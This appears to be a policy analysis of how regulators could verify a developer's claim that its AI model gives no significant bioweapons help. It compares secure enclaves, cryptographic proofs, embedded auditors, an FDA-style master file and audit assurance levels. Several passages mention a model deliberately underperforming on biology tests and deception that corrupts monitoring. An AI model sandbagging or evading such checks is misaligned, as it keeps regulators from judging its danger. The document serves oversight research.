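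The dollar figures are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues for audits with roughly this depth of access.

Cryptographic proofs could cost the least of the arrangements, although they look the most expensive. One H100 could generate proofs for 300 short answers in under an hour, while even a basic audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars in people's time. The developer would first have to pay engineers to convert its model into a form that works with the proof system, and somebody would still have to test that model. Most of a regulator's budget would therefore go on experts whichever arrangement it chose.

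The two arrangements that best protect the weights, enclave tests and proofs, also reveal the least about whether a model is dangerous. A model that deliberately answers biology questions badly could pass an enclave test and produce valid proofs. An embedded evaluator would have a better chance of noticing, perhaps because an engineer mentioned that an earlier checkpoint scored much higher. The public might still never learn of it, because companies can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with most of what METR found most informative.

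### FDA's idea of a master file for AI models

The closest proposal to a drug master file for AI is a discussion paper that FDA released on 18 August 2026. It covers medical devices that use generative AI, including devices that companies build on another developer's model. According to MedTech Dive, FDA wants to solve the problem that neither the device maker nor the agency may know how the underlying model works.

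Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the suggested "Foundation Model Device Master File". A developer could voluntarily send FDA confidential information about its model, including its architecture, training data sources, known failures, results for different patient groups, safeguards and update commitments. With the developer's permission, a device maker could cite the file without reading it. FDA would not be clearing the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

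The law firm Covington (2026) adds that developers might submit the information as model cards, short documents describing a model's uses, tests and limits. Many developers already publish model cards, so a file that contained little else would save device makers some paperwork but give FDA's reviewers almost no new information.

The idea is far from being a rule. On its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA states that the paper is not draft guidance and does not consider whether the agency would need new legal powers. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

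### An invented file for the weapons claim

FDA's proposal concerns harm to patients, so a file supporting the weapons claim would need different contents. In an invented example, a developer called Tessel submits a file on its general-purpose model to an AI regulator. Wardline, which makes hospital software, is using the model to build an assistant for infection specialists. It wants Tessel to relax the biology filter, which blocks too many legitimate questions about pathogens.

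| Part of the file | Contents | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Commitments to the weights, filters and routing rules, each with a permanent label | Proofs can tie answers to the weights; an enclave can cover the filters too |
| Biology tests | The questions, every run including failed ones, and the graders' scores | An auditor can run new questions in an enclave |
| Training | Data sources, material removed, methods, and differences from earlier versions | Mainly records and interviews, because proofs of a full training run cost too much |
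| Safeguards | How the refusals and filters work, and known ways round them | An auditor with structured access can attack them |
| Operations | Monitoring logs, incidents, and who can change the public service | An embedded evaluator or an inspector can compare the records with practice |

Any company that builds on the model could cite the file if Tessel gave it a letter of authorization. The letter would name one version of the model and one filter setting. A company that fine-tuned the model would also have to submit tests of its altered version, since the file would not cover it.

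Suppose the file shows that the model is safely below the regulator's limit with the usual filter, but close to the limit without a filter. The regulator finds the file adequate for a company whose software books appointments, but inadequate for Wardline. It explains the problem in full to Tessel, but tells Wardline only that the file does not support a relaxed filter. Wardline could then propose limiting the relaxed filter to hospital staff whose identity it has checked.

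Tessel would have to tell the regulator and every company with a letter before it changed the weights, loosened a filter, rerouted biology questions or gave the model new tools. It could tighten a filter immediately and report the change afterwards, because waiting would leave a known weakness unfixed.

Some changes happen by accident, so the regulator could also have an auditor ask the public service 1,000 secret hazardous questions every day through ordinary accounts. If the model normally refuses 90% of them, a refusal rate of 87% or lower would trigger a review. Chance alone would cause a rate that low about once every two years, assuming each answer varies independently.

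### Where the comparison with drugs breaks

Huahai used its flawed valsartan process for years, but AI services can change noticeably in a week. Reviewing every change in advance would slow down urgent repairs as well as careless updates. FDA already lets device makers agree on some future changes with it in advance, but Hall Render notes that changes to generative AI may be hard to specify beforehand. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own records to FDA's permission before each change.

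FDA can also send inspectors to the plant that a drug file describes. No comparable inspectorate routinely visits AI developers to compare their files with their practice. The European Commission's power to test models comes closest, but testing a model would not reveal that the company had left runs out of its records.

Drug reviewers usually have an agreed specification as well. For Halden's solvent, they could compare the impurity with a limit of 1.5 micrograms a day. There is no agreed threshold for "significant" help with a weapon, and no agreed test to measure it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) raises a related objection, that FDA's paper discusses how to assess AI devices without explaining how a manufacturer should set the requirements a device must meet. She says this question should arguably come first, and she is right, because a reviewer cannot call a file adequate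 without knowing what it has to show.

Finally, officials may lack the skill to evaluate the file. FDA has hundreds of people who assess generic drugs, and they still missed the danger in valsartan. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is asking whether qualified outsiders could run some of the tests on AI devices. Outsiders would help, but the regulator would still need staff who can recognise a bad test.

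### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs in the table are their estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Cost | What could still escape the auditor | Their forecast of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and some documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
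| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews and some continuous monitoring | $1 million or more | Problems outside the auditor's samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
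| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that the designers never imagined | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends at least an AAL-1 audit for every frontier developer, and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. It considers the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and its dates for them assume large investments that had not yet been made. An AAL-4 audit would have to satisfy a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity. The paper suggests that an agreement between the United States and China might need that much confidence.

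The levels grade an audit of a whole company. An auditor can correctly describe a company's best-known model and miss a riskier one that staff use internally without filters. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". The weapons claim covers only the public model, but a regulator concerned about weapons would also want to know about the internal one.

Structured access alone usually supports an AAL-1 audit. Adding fine-tuning, internal signals and staff interviews brings it closer to AAL-2. During its eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR had much of the access that AAL-2 requires, but it concentrated on the pace of AI research. A confidential file does not reach AAL-1 without independent tests, although an AAL-2 auditor would want to read the kind of documents it contains.

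No assurance level corresponds to enclaves or proofs alone. AAL-4 requires hardware attestation and cryptographic records, but a company that uses them for one narrow test has not had an AAL-4 audit. It might have hidden a second model, which neither tool would detect.

### What the September taxonomy rated as ready

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI models in use on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (two to three years), in need of research (five to ten years) and speculative. A second rater independently assessed seven of the 20, giving five the same rating and differing by one point on the other two.

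| Method | Ansari's rating, September 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves that attest to a model's answers | Near-term | Still fair for a public service; companies have already piloted single tests |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | Needs research | Near-term for random checks of short answers |
| Reports of capability tests | Deployable now, but unsigned | The same; a signed result now looks closer |

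Ansari's evidence on commercial products dates from May 2026, before Google DeepMind announced its enclave pilot and Anthropic published FlashProve. The rating for proofs partly reflected that researchers had demonstrated them only on small models. FlashProve has since worked on a model with 400 billion weights. It is still far too slow to prove every answer, as Ansari said such systems were, but a regulator that checks a random sample needs proofs only for the answers in that sample.

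Longer texts remain a problem. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens, four times FlashProve's limit, but for models about a twelfth the size. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. A regulator that demanded 300 proofs a month would reach that number in under six years, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

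Calling a method "deployable" can also overstate its readiness. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 methods rest on technology already in commercial use, but that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skill. For example, cloud companies offer tools that produce test reports, but none of the tools Ansari examined signs the results, so a developer could alter a score before sending it to a regulator.

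### Should the regulator simply see everything?

On one view, none of this machinery would be needed if the law let officials see whatever they wanted. Drug reviewers already read manufacturers' secrets every day. Officials who must request each document can ask only for those they know exist, and companies may not disclose everything relevant. Some valsartan suppliers, for example, left a crucial ingredient out of the process they described. Even Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditors, would give an AAL-3 auditor authority to examine any system or decision.

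Officials could inspect the weights on the developer's own machines without keeping copies, since developers can object that governments might lose what they collect. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies, and they suspect there are more cases.

Capacity is a more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do the work alone. But governments would still need skilled officials to notice when an auditor does a poor job. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees American companies' financial auditors, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That body would compete with auditors and developers for the same few experts.

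Even an official who read the complete weights file would not know whether thousands of servers were running it, so random proofs would help even a regulator with full access. The best rule is probably to give regulators a legal right to inspect anything, while having them keep very little of what they inspect.

### A combination that could work

A regulator could use each arrangement for the links it covers best. For the weapons claim, the check might run like this:

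1. The developer lodges a master file with commitments to its weights, filters and routing rules.
2. The regulator appoints an auditor and pays it from a levy on developers. The auditor's staff work inside the company, compare the file with the original logs and look for tests that the developer left out.
3. Inspectors seal a machine with listed chips, and the auditor's staff stay with it during the test. The public model's weights go into an enclave on that machine, which checks them against the commitment.
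4. Inside the enclave, the auditor fine-tunes a copy to remove its refusals and asks it secret biology questions. Biologists grade the answers in a secure room.
5. Each month, the regulator picks 300 biology answers that customers have already received, and the developer proves that they came from the committed weights.
6. The auditor tests the filters through ordinary accounts. If the weights change or the filters weaken, the finding lapses until someone repeats the relevant tests.

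The auditor can create the version that does not refuse by fine-tuning the public weights inside the enclave, so nobody has to trust the developer to supply a closely related model. The enclave would have to test the whole-number version of the model that FlashProve can prove, and the developer would have to serve that same version to customers.

The monthly checks become more powerful as samples accumulate. If one biology answer in 1,000 came from another model, a single month's sample would have only a 26% chance of including one, compared with 97% for a year's samples. These checks would not cover answers longer than FlashProve's limit, so either the auditor would have to rely on logs for those answers or the developer would have to serve them from enclaves.

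The weakest point is the validity of the biology test. Fine-tuning may not bring out everything the model can do, and a model that answers test questions well may not be much help in a laboratory. The most realistic study of novices took eight weeks in a real laboratory, and a regulator could not repeat it for every new version of a model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the test has a 70% chance of being valid and each of the other four links has a 99% chance of holding. If the links are independent, all five hold 67% of the time. Better cryptography and hardware might raise each of the four to 99.9%, but the total would rise only to 70%. Raising the test's validity from 70% to 80% would raise the total to 77%, so the regulator should spend any additional money on biologists who can improve the test.
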